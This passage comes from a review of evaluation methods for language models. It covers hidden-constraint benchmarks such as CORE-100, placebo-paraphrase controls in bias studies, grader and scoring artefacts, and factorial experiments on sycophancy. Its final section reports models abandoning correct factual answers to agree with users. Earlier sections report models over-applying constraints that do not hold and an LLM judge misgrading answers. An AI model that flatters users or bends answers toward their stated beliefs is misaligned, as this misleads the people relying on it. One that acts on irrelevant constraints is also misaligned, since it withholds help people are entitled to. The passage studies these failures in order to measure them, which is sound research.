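None of the seven models had a flat curve for the car wash. Li and colleagues repeated the sweep with two other errands, filling a car's tank and replacing a flat tyre, and the correlation with the coffee shop curve was at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and errand. The constraint made the models less likely to choose walking, but distance still affected their answers when it should not have. Six of the models switched to driving only when the car wash was far enough away that they might have chosen driving even without the constraint.

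The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The curves can be highly correlated without being parallel, since one could be much flatter than the other. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two scores is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. The coffee shop and car wash questions also differ in more than the constraint, and those other differences may account for part of the gap. But the main conclusion depends only on the slope of the car wash curve.

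GPT-OSS-120B recommends driving to the car wash at every distance, yet its curve slopes like the others. It answers correctly because it starts with little preference for walking. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away is only 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 makes it favour driving. The same shift would leave GPT-OSS-20B, which starts at 4.6, in favour of walking. In the tyre errand, the average shift for GPT-OSS-120B was only −0.5, and the model favoured walking when the shop was 10 metres away.

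A single pair of questions would not have revealed this, because at 10 metres GPT-OSS-120B correctly favours walking to the coffee shop and driving to the car wash. The sweep shows that the margin is narrow, and sampled answers suggest that it may disappear in ordinary use. When Wunderlich asked GPT-OSS-120B the car wash question ten times, with different wording, a distance of 50 metres and a request for its reasoning, only one answer recommended driving. Because the conditions differed, this result does not contradict the log-odds scores, but it does mean that the scores are a poor guide to the answers users get from this model.

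Li and colleagues also varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the required service, and how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the constraint were again correlated, with values from 0.51 to 0.94, but this time the shifts were large enough for five of six models to choose correctly at every price and four of six at every distance. A model can therefore answer every question correctly even though the irrelevant cue still influences it.

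### How common the error is

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to find out whether the problem extends beyond cars. Its 142 basic scenarios each combine one of five kinds of hidden constraint with a misleading cue, which may be a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a name that sounds suitable. The other prompts are variants and controls. Each of fourteen models answered every prompt ten times, and another language model graded the answers.

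| Kind of constraint | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| All 142 scenarios | | 84.2% |

The models handled most hidden constraints well, but 12 of the 14 did worst on presence constraints. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% of these right, compared with 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mean accuracy also rose as the cue became weaker, from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3%, in 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote with strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue.

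These scores do not measure how often a model was right because of the constraint, and other tests have the same limitation. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that eight models averaged 40% on questions with an implicit physical constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car. It has only five questions of this type and no counterparts without the constraint, so a model could do well on them by always choosing the vehicle.

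HOB includes 141 rewritten prompts in which the constraint no longer applies. Mean accuracy on these was only 73.9%, which suggests that some models choose the cautious option by default. But the rewrites changed too much to establish this. One rewrite replaced a car wash before a road trip with a gift card for a friend's birthday, and the two versions differed in length by an average of ten words. Of 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked, only four were similar enough to count as minimal pairs. The automatic grader was also less reliable on the rewritten prompts.

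### CORE-100 and its four conditions

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in four versions. One scenario involves a couch.

- **Active:** The constraint applies but the prompt does not state it. A couch is too heavy to carry.
- **Removed:** One fact changes so that the constraint no longer applies. The couch becomes a lamp.
- **Explicit:** The Active version gains a clause that states the constraint without giving the answer: "the couch is far too heavy to carry".
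- **SalienceControl:** The Active version gains an irrelevant clause of similar length in the same place: "the couch has a light gray fabric cover".

The Active and Removed versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and never by more than two words. The other two versions, Explicit and SalienceControl, test whether a model that misses the constraint can use it once someone points it out. Comparing Explicit only with Active would mix the effect of pointing out the constraint with the effect of adding any clause, so the researchers compare Explicit with SalienceControl.

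The language model Claude drafted the scenarios, and human raters determined the correct answers. For each version of 141 candidate scenarios, five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators chose the action they preferred. No rater saw two versions of a scenario in the same round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

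Li and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the models' answers. This prevented them from picking the scenarios or statistical tests that gave the most striking results. During the study, however, they lowered the required rating for how natural a prompt sounds from 4 to 3 out of 5. Even the unedited Active versions averaged only 3.96, and they based the change on the human ratings alone.

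### Scoring both versions

Ten models then answered every prompt seven times by choosing between two options. One is the option that the constraint calls for, such as driving, and the other is the option that the cue suggests, such as walking. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the first option in the Active version, where it is correct, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same option in the Removed version, where it is wrong. The model's selectivity is the difference:

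S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores the constraint has a selectivity of 0, even if it always drives and so gets every Active question right. Averaging the accuracies on the two versions puts the same information on an ordinary accuracy scale:

balanced accuracy = ½ [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

A model can make two kinds of error. Over-activation is acting on a constraint that does not apply, and its rate is p_R. Under-activation is missing a constraint that does apply, as in the original car wash error, and its rate is 1 − p_A. Subtracting the balanced accuracy from the accuracy on Active questions gives

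p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = ½ (over-activation − under-activation)

A test with only Active questions therefore overstates a model's balanced accuracy when over-activation is more common than under-activation. For GPT-5.4, p_A is 0.92 and p_R is 0.31, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805. It over-activates in 31% of cases and under-activates in 8%, so the Active questions alone overstate its balanced accuracy by (0.31 − 0.08) / 2, or about 0.11.

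| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.083 |
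| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – |

All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, and the overstatement remained statistically significant for each after a correction for multiple tests. Scoring both versions also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 got every Active question right but came fourth in balanced accuracy, because it chose the constrained option in 18% of its answers to the Removed versions. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The confidence intervals of the top five models overlap, so their order is uncertain, but GPT-5.4 is clearly less selective than any of them.

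The human raters had a selectivity of 0.867, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded it, by a margin well within the uncertainty. The raters also chose the constrained option in about 10% of their judgements on the Removed versions, so over-activation is not entirely specific to models. The human selectivity is optimistic, because the same ratings determined which scenarios qualified. People do worse on the original car wash question, at least when they answer quickly. Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive.

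### Where the two errors occur

Over-activation was about equally common for every kind of constraint, with average rates between 19% and 28%. Under-activation occurred mostly with presence constraints. On the 16 presence scenarios, the models chose the constrained option in 73% of answers to the Active versions, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. This breakdown was not preregistered, but it agrees with the results from HOB.

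Accuracy varied widely between models around these averages. On the Active presence questions, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. These last two models no longer made the original error on this set, and almost all their remaining errors were over-activation. A defence that reminded them to look for hidden constraints could hardly improve their accuracy on Active questions and might increase over-activation.

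The car wash question had been public for five months when Li and colleagues ran CORE-100 in July 2026, so some models may have learned the answer from discussions of it. The Removed versions partly control for this, because a model that had only learned to prefer driving would get them wrong.

A single question can also misrepresent a model's ability. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away. In 20 attempts without further instructions, the model never recommended driving, which was the correct answer. On the presence scenarios in CORE-100, 69% of its answers were correct.

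Stating the constraint helped the models that had often missed it. Llama 4 Scout was correct in 97% of its answers to the Explicit versions and 81% to the versions with an irrelevant clause, a gain of 16 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points, Qwen3-32B gained 11, and no other model gained more than 7. Adding the irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points from the plain Active version, so the gains came from the information in the explicit clause. These models can evidently use the constraint when it is stated, and many of their errors come from failing to infer or apply it.

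Forcing models to choose between two options makes the answers easy to count, but when giving ordinary advice, a model may discuss both options or ask what the person intends. All the scenarios are in English, and the results are for the model versions available in July 2026.

### Newer models on related tests

Two related tests include newer models than CORE-100 does. In May 2026, Horrocks put a version of the car wash question to several consumer chat services (*The Carwash Test, Part II*, 2026). GPT-5.5 answered correctly with its thinking mode on and incorrectly with it off, while GPT-5.4 was wrong in both modes. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in the mode where it decides how much to reason. Horrocks recorded only one answer per setting and did not ask a matching question without the constraint, so we can't tell from the results how reliable the correct answers are or what produced them.

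*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to carry out the task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time, up from 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. The pass rates are low partly because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed, and the rates are not estimates of how often such errors occur in everyday use.

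Pass rates were lower on requests that contained more numbers. This is weaker evidence than a sweep, because requests with more numbers may also be harder in other ways. Wu and colleagues also examined cases where a model noticed the problem but complied anyway. They then asked four models about these cases as plain questions of fact, without the task, and over 90% of the answers were correct. That result is consistent with the gains from the Explicit versions in CORE-100, although a model that has already noticed a problem is especially likely to know the relevant fact.

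The main results from this test cover only impossible requests, so they have the same limitation as accuracy on Active questions. A model that found a reason to reject every request would pass every case. Researchers could measure over-activation by changing one fact in each request to make it possible, such as replacing the slotted spoon with a ladle, and checking whether the model then helps.

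## Telling a feature's effect from the effect of any rewording

The small edit in a minimal pair changes the wording as well as the feature, and a model may react to either. If any edit of that size would have changed the model's answer, the feature does not explain the change.

Researchers in causal inference call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the change of interest with other changes. Yang and colleagues point out in *Compared to What?* that experimenters also have to choose how to word the edit. They can change a patient's gender by swapping pronouns or by stating the gender outright, and a model may respond differently to the two, in which case there is no single effect of gender to measure.

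Rewording alone changes a noticeable share of answers. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 MMLU questions and six rewrites of each that were supposed to leave the task unchanged. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions wrong, or about 8%. Gemma 4 31B got 185 of 2,568 wrong, or about 7%, by the same measure. The researchers read each answer from the model's token scores, so random sampling did not affect the results.

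*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase about a patient's background to each case and makes the model always pick its most probable token. This rules out sampling noise as the cause of a changed prediction, but adding a different phrase might have changed it too.

### Placebo edits

Patients in medical trials may improve merely because they received a pill, so doctors give some of them a placebo. Similarly, a placebo edit rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Yang and colleagues use four steps to compare placebo edits with edits that change the feature being tested.

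1. Make the targeted edit, such as a gender swap, and calculate the share of tokens it changes.
2. Paraphrase the original prompt so that about the same share of tokens changes. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target.
3. Give the model all three versions. Measure how far its answer to the edited prompt diverges from its answer to the original, and do the same for the paraphrase.
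4. Test whether the targeted edit causes more divergence than the paraphrase, comparing the two item by item.

One of their cases is a post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the post's 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache".

The size of the paraphrase matters because larger edits cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%, although the paraphrases were meant to be harmless. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look unimportant, and a heavily rewritten prompt would look influential if the paraphrase changed only one word.

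When the feature is a block of added text, other text of the same length, like the irrelevant clause in CORE-100, is a more natural placebo than a paraphrase. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text as a control in studies of worked examples, because adding examples also makes the prompt longer. For error messages meant to help a model repair its code, *Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses placebo messages that keep the format but remove the relevant content or describe an error from another task.

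Some effects are clearly larger than the placebo's. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tests whether misleading text can make a model contradict what an image shows. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with neutral paragraphs of matching length, but a single persuasive paragraph lowered it much more. Most of that loss must have come from the paragraph's content rather than its length.

### Measuring how far an answer moves

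The simplest measure of divergence is the flip rate, the share of items on which the answer changes:

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(pᵢ) ≠ f(pᵢ′)]

Here N is the number of items, pᵢ is an original prompt, pᵢ′ is its edited version and f gives the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match.

The flip rate misses every shift that does not cross the decision boundary, the point at which another answer becomes the most probable. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing the full probabilities:

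JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_k P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ_k Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

P and Q are the model's probabilities for each possible answer k before and after the edit, and M is their average. JSD is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when no answer is possible both before and after the edit. Two invented cases show how the measures can disagree.

| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
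|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| Falls from 0.51 to 0.49 | Yes | 0.0003 |

The first edit moves the model much further, yet only the second one counts towards the flip rate.

Because JSD gives one value per item, researchers can subtract the placebo's value from the targeted edit's:

Dᵢ = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

A paired t-test then checks whether the average of Dᵢ is greater than zero by more than chance would explain. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They draw items at random with replacement from the dataset, recompute the difference between the two flip rates, and repeat this a thousand times or more to see how much the difference varies.

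A model with 8 billion parameters, answering 919 medical questions, produced the flip rates mentioned earlier of 14.9% for a gender swap and 14.1% for a paraphrase. That difference is well within chance. A model with 70 billion parameters changed fewer answers, 7.4% after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, but the gap was wider and statistically significant. Gender apparently affected the larger model, but the excess over the paraphrase rate was 1.4 points, about a fifth of the raw flip rate for gender swaps.

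### Re-analysing a study of medical advice

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that language models are more sensitive than human annotators to a patient's gender and to the style of the patient's message. They used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to edit these features, and asked for treatment decisions such as whether the patient should manage the problem at home.

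Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 cases and added matched paraphrases. They tested four edits (swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language) on three questions and two Llama 3.1 models, using five measures of divergence. Only 5 of the resulting 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language and the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, that model's flip rate was 17 points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrase. Even this comparison slightly favours the edit, because colourful language often changed so much text that GPT-5.2 could not write an equally large paraphrase.

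Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question. The models did change their answers after these edits, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that any rewording of similar size would have changed them about as often.

Using sampling noise as the only control would have led to a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues measured this noise by drawing ten answers to every prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than sampling noise could explain, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases. That comparison uses a different statistic and is stricter in other ways too, so the use of paraphrases as the control may not account for all 12 failures.

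A replication of an older GPT-2 study of racial bias in pain treatment gave a similar result. After correction for multiple tests, 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, but so were 18 of the 28 matching paraphrase comparisons.

### The direction of an effect

Flip rate and JSD measure how much answers change but not in which direction. Suppose a gender swap raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 on every item, while a paraphrase raises it by 1 on half the items and lowers it by 1 on the other half. If the model starts out undecided, both edits produce the same JSD. Only the gender swap makes "yes" more likely overall, which is what matters in a study of bias.

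Yang and colleagues measure direction with a signed regression:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Δᵢ is the log-odds score for the edited text minus the score for its paraphrase. The sign dᵢ is +1 when the edit makes the person female and −1 when it makes the person male, and εᵢ is the unexplained remainder. Random shifts cancel out across items, and β estimates the consistent shift.

They applied this to Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, by asking two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Across 4,472 biographies, β was about −0.5 for both models, which means that making the person female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. The models' scores were usually so far from the boundary between the two answers that the swap flipped fewer than 1% more answers than the paraphrase. Anyone relying on the flip rate would have concluded that the models were almost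 unbiased.

The results on DiscrimEval are harder to interpret. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test, built from 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. In that study, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people. The raw effects looked similar when Yang and colleagues ran the test on two Llama 3.1 models. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 demographic contrasts produced significantly more divergence than matched paraphrases.

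The models are different, so this does not refute the original finding, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Tamkin and colleagues had also checked for wording effects by rewriting their questions in several styles, including bulleted lists and emotional appeals. The pattern of discrimination remained, so it is unlikely to come from any one wording.

The re-analysis also used only unsigned measures, which cannot distinguish a consistent shift from equally large random ones. An average shift of one unit across 70 decisions could be a real bias even if paraphrases move individual answers just as far. A signed comparison with the paraphrases would help show whether there is a bias.

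### What a null result means

So many null results could mean that the method cannot detect anything, so Yang and colleagues included a positive control, an edit that must have an effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, which was 84 and 96 points more often than with the paraphrase.

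The negative control was the same question with the patient made one year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant at the 5% level. In simulations with no true effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

One objection to the method is that a paraphrase may alter the meaning. "Fairly" and "somewhat" are not perfect synonyms, and a small change of emphasis can matter in a medical case. Hu, Wang and colleagues had an AI system screen 746 new rewrites of another set of questions. It rejected 18 for changing the meaning and was uncertain about 11. Such errors inflate the placebo's effect, so a targeted edit needs a larger effect to exceed it. The test is therefore more likely to miss a real effect than to produce a false positive.

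The number of items also limits what the test can detect. If two edits each flip 10% of answers independently, their measured flip rates on 100 items must differ by about 11 points to pass the threshold that Yang and colleagues used for the medical questions. The test would usually miss a gender effect of five points. JSD is more sensitive, as their simulations confirm, but a null result on 100 cases still does not show that there is no effect.

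### Rewriting twice

Comparing an edit with paraphrases shows whether the edit has more effect than a rewording, but it does not remove unwanted changes from the edit. These changes can be substantial when a language model writes the edits. For example, GPT-4o also tends to correct the spelling of a film review when asked to change only its sentiment.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction. They study reward models, which score answers and help to train other models, and want to know how much a property of an answer affects its score. The obvious method is to rewrite an answer without the property and compare the two scores. RATE instead rewrites the answer twice, first removing the property and then restoring it, and compares the two rewrites:

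single rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite)

double rewrite: R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite)

R is the score. Both texts in the second comparison have been through GPT-4o, so its corrections affect both scores and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a property that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more mistakes, the error in the first kind of estimate grew, but the second kind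 stayed near zero.

The cancellation assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with the property. A rewriter that lengthens texts when making them more polite and shortens them when making them less polite would violate the first assumption. RATE's estimate of the effect of politeness would then include the effect of length.

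In tests of several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers suggested a strong preference for length, but RATE found a much weaker one. Researchers could use the same method on prompts by comparing two rewritten versions with each other, instead of comparing a rewritten prompt with the original.

### Errors made by the grader

A measured effect can also come from the grading. Grading mistakes that occur at the same rate in both conditions usually just make the effect look smaller, but mistakes that depend on the condition can create an effect where none exists.

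Li and colleagues found an extreme case when they audited language models as judges. They took 480 answers to CORE-100, 120 from each version of the scenarios. A simple program had already identified the option chosen in each answer. GPT-5.4 then graded every answer under two sets of instructions. One set contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, and with it GPT-5.4 agreed with the program on all 480 answers.

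The other instructions also described the constraint each scenario was designed to test, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. This description was the same for all versions, including the Removed ones, where the constraint does not apply. The judge agreed with the program on all 360 answers to the other versions, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to the Removed versions as wrong. The models' true error rate on all 120 answers to the Removed versions was 20%, but the rate calculated from the judge's grades was 99%.

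Telling the judge what the question tested made it grade answers against a constraint that the edit had removed. A researcher relying on those grades would have reported that the models over-activate almost every time. Li and colleagues avoided this in their main results by using the program to identify the models' choices.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Simpler scoring methods can also exaggerate how much models react to rewording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they first used log-likelihood scoring, which picks the option the model assigns the highest probability instead of letting the model write an answer. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation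 of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and a judge compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their human grading supports this for average accuracy but not for individual answers. Graders marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The marks varied across templates for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Average accuracy can stay stable because some answers improve while others get worse. An experiment that counts flips therefore still needs a placebo, even with perfect grading.

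More recent models show both kinds of sensitivity. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89% across these combinations. In the standard set-up, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly on average. They were correct under every option order on 60% of the questions, under every prompt format on 40% and under both scoring methods on 31%.

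The choice of scoring method had the largest effect, but changing the method also meant changing the prompt, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Option order can be changed on its own, and doing so still affected many answers.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that variation between items, wordings and repeated runs shrinks as researchers average over more of them. The effect of the scoring method remains unless they also average over several methods. If they don't, they should report how much the result depends on the method they chose.

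### Repeated samples, clustered errors and many tests

*Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much a model's scores vary between wordings of the same question, in addition to the variation between questions and between samples described earlier. With a single sample per wording, researchers cannot separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, so the estimate is an upper bound. Sometimes rewording adds little variation beyond that noise. In *PRISM* (2026), which evaluates AI reviewers of scientific papers, paraphrasing the instructions changed which flaws the system extracted about as much as rerunning the original instructions did.

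Repeated samples reduce this noise, but they do not count as separate evidence. Answers to the same item tend to agree, and statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. With n items, m samples per item and a correlation of ρ between samples for the same item, the data are worth only

effective sample size = n m / [1 + (m − 1) ρ]

independent observations. Li and colleagues drew seven answers to each CORE-100 prompt, which makes 700 for the 100 Active scenarios. If the answers to each scenario always agreed, they would be worth 100 observations, and an analysis that counted 700 would make the standard error about 2.6 times too small. Some models come close to this. Claude Opus 4.6 was right all seven times on 95% of the prompts across the four versions, and right at most four times on the rest.

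There are two common ways to handle clustering. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a 2026 study of biased user messages, uses cluster-robust standard errors, which allow answers within a scenario to be correlated. Li and colleagues use a bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios, with all their answers, instead of single answers.

A study with many edits, questions and models runs many tests, and some will look significant by chance. If 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to each group of 12 tests in the medical study, which gave a threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Li and colleagues use Holm's method, which applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step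 for the others. It gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real effects.

Any such correction makes small effects harder to detect. On DiscrimEval, the threshold for 14 contrasts was about 0.0036. For the larger Llama model, 7 of the 14 had a p-value below 0.05 on at least one of the five measures, but the smallest was 0.007, so none met the threshold. Some of these may be real effects that 70 decisions were too few to confirm. Others may be chance results, since the lowest of five p-values is often small even when there is no effect.

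## Varying several features at once: what makes models agree with users

Unlike the question "Is Beethoven the greatest composer?", the message "I am convinced that Beethoven is the greatest composer" is a statement, reveals an opinion, expresses certainty and uses the first person. If a model agrees more readily after the statement, comparing the two cannot show which of these features is responsible.

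Researchers can separate the effects of such features with a factorial experiment, which varies them in combination instead of one at a time. Several teams have run factorial or similar experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to believe or want.

### Main effects and interactions

The simplest factorial experiment has two features with two settings each, which makes four kinds of prompt. The invented numbers below show how often a model agrees with a false claim.

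| Invented example | "The user ..." | "I ..." |
|---|---|---|
| "... believe(s) that" | 10% | 15% |
| "... am/is certain that" | 20% | 55% |

The main effect of a feature is the difference it makes on average across the settings of the other feature:

main effect of certainty = (20 + 55)/2 − (10 + 15)/2 = 25 points

main effect of the first person = (15 + 55)/2 − (10 + 20)/2 = 20 points

Neither average describes the effect in any one case. Certainty adds 10 points in the third person and 40 in the first. The difference of 30 points is the interaction, and the formula given earlier for two cues in a prompt gives the same result: 55 − 20 − 15 + 10. A researcher who started from "The user believes that" and changed one feature at a time would have measured gains of 10 and 5 points, and so would have expected 25% agreement with both changes together, instead of 55%.

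The number of combinations grows quickly with each added feature, and each prompt must actually have the features it is labelled with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, crossed five kinds of claim with seven tactics, such as flattery and hostility, and with different levels of stakes and openness to disagreement, making 210 combinations. They then gave two automated judges one prompt from each combination without showing them the intended tactic. Both judges detected the tactic in 75.7% of the prompts, but both considered it dominant in only 23.3%. The researchers therefore do not treat the labels as cleanly separated causes. Fixed phrases such as "I believe that" avoid this problem but sound less natural.

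### Statements, certainty and the first person

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used fixed phrases of this kind in *Ask Don't Tell*. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no clear answer, such as "Is pineapple an acceptable topping on pizza in Italian cuisine?" A language model turned each question into ten matched variants: a plain statement and statements beginning "I believe that", "the user believes that", "I am convinced that" and "the user is convinced that", each in affirmative and negative versions. The design is nested, because certainty and grammatical person vary only among the variants that are not questions.

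GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated every answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including excessive agreement and flattery, for a total of 0 to 15.

Dubois and colleagues report that non-questions scored 24 percentage points higher than questions. If this means 24% of the scale, the gap is 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with the median score of 1 they also report. The coefficients of their statistical model are clearer. Each measures how far a wording shifts the log-odds of a higher score away from the average.

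| Wording | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
| Belief (average of "I" and "the user") | 0.72 |
| Conviction (average of "I" and "the user") | 0.82 |
| "The user" (average of belief and conviction) | 0.66 |
| "I" (average of belief and conviction) | 0.88 |

Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with certainty, from statements to beliefs to convictions, but only the step from belief to conviction changes certainty alone. The step from statement to belief, 0.86, may come from mentioning a person who holds the opinion, since "Pineapple is an acceptable topping" is not obviously less certain than "I believe that pineapple is an acceptable topping". The step from belief to conviction is 0.10, which raises the odds of a higher score by about 11%, compared with about 25% for switching from "the user" to "I".

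The statistical model has separate terms for wording, topic, model and judge, but no interactions between them. It therefore cannot show whether, for example, certainty affects GPT-4o more than GPT-5, or whether the measured effect of wording differs between the two judges.

The large gap between questions and statements also has two possible causes. The questions differ from the statements in grammatical form, but they also reveal no opinion, so a model has little to agree with. This comparison alone doesn't establish that the grammatical form matters, though Dubois and colleagues went on to test rewriting statements as questions as a defence.

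### Right and wrong opinions about facts

Agreeing with a user is only a mistake if the user is wrong. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) therefore used 42,608 factual questions with short, checkable answers. Each of 14 open models answered every question with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. The opinions were framed in 21 ways, which fell into eight groups such as confidence, expertise and social pressure. A program marked an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer.

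The experiment crosses the framing with the correctness of the opinion, but it never combines two framings, such as an expert who is also very sure, so it can't detect interactions between framings.

Seo and colleagues knew whether the model had answered correctly when the prompt contained no opinion, so they could calculate four flip rates. The figures are averages over nine topics.

| Answer without an opinion | User's opinion | Change | Rate |
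|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Becomes wrong | 19.5% |
| Right | Right | Becomes wrong | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Becomes right | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Becomes right | 9.6% |

A single flip rate would count the harmful change in the first row and the helpful change in the third as the same, and it would hide failures to change. Models abandoned a right answer in 19.5% of cases when the user was wrong, and kept a wrong answer in 47.2% of cases when the user had supplied the right one. A model that ignored every opinion would never make the first error but would make the second whenever a user corrected it.

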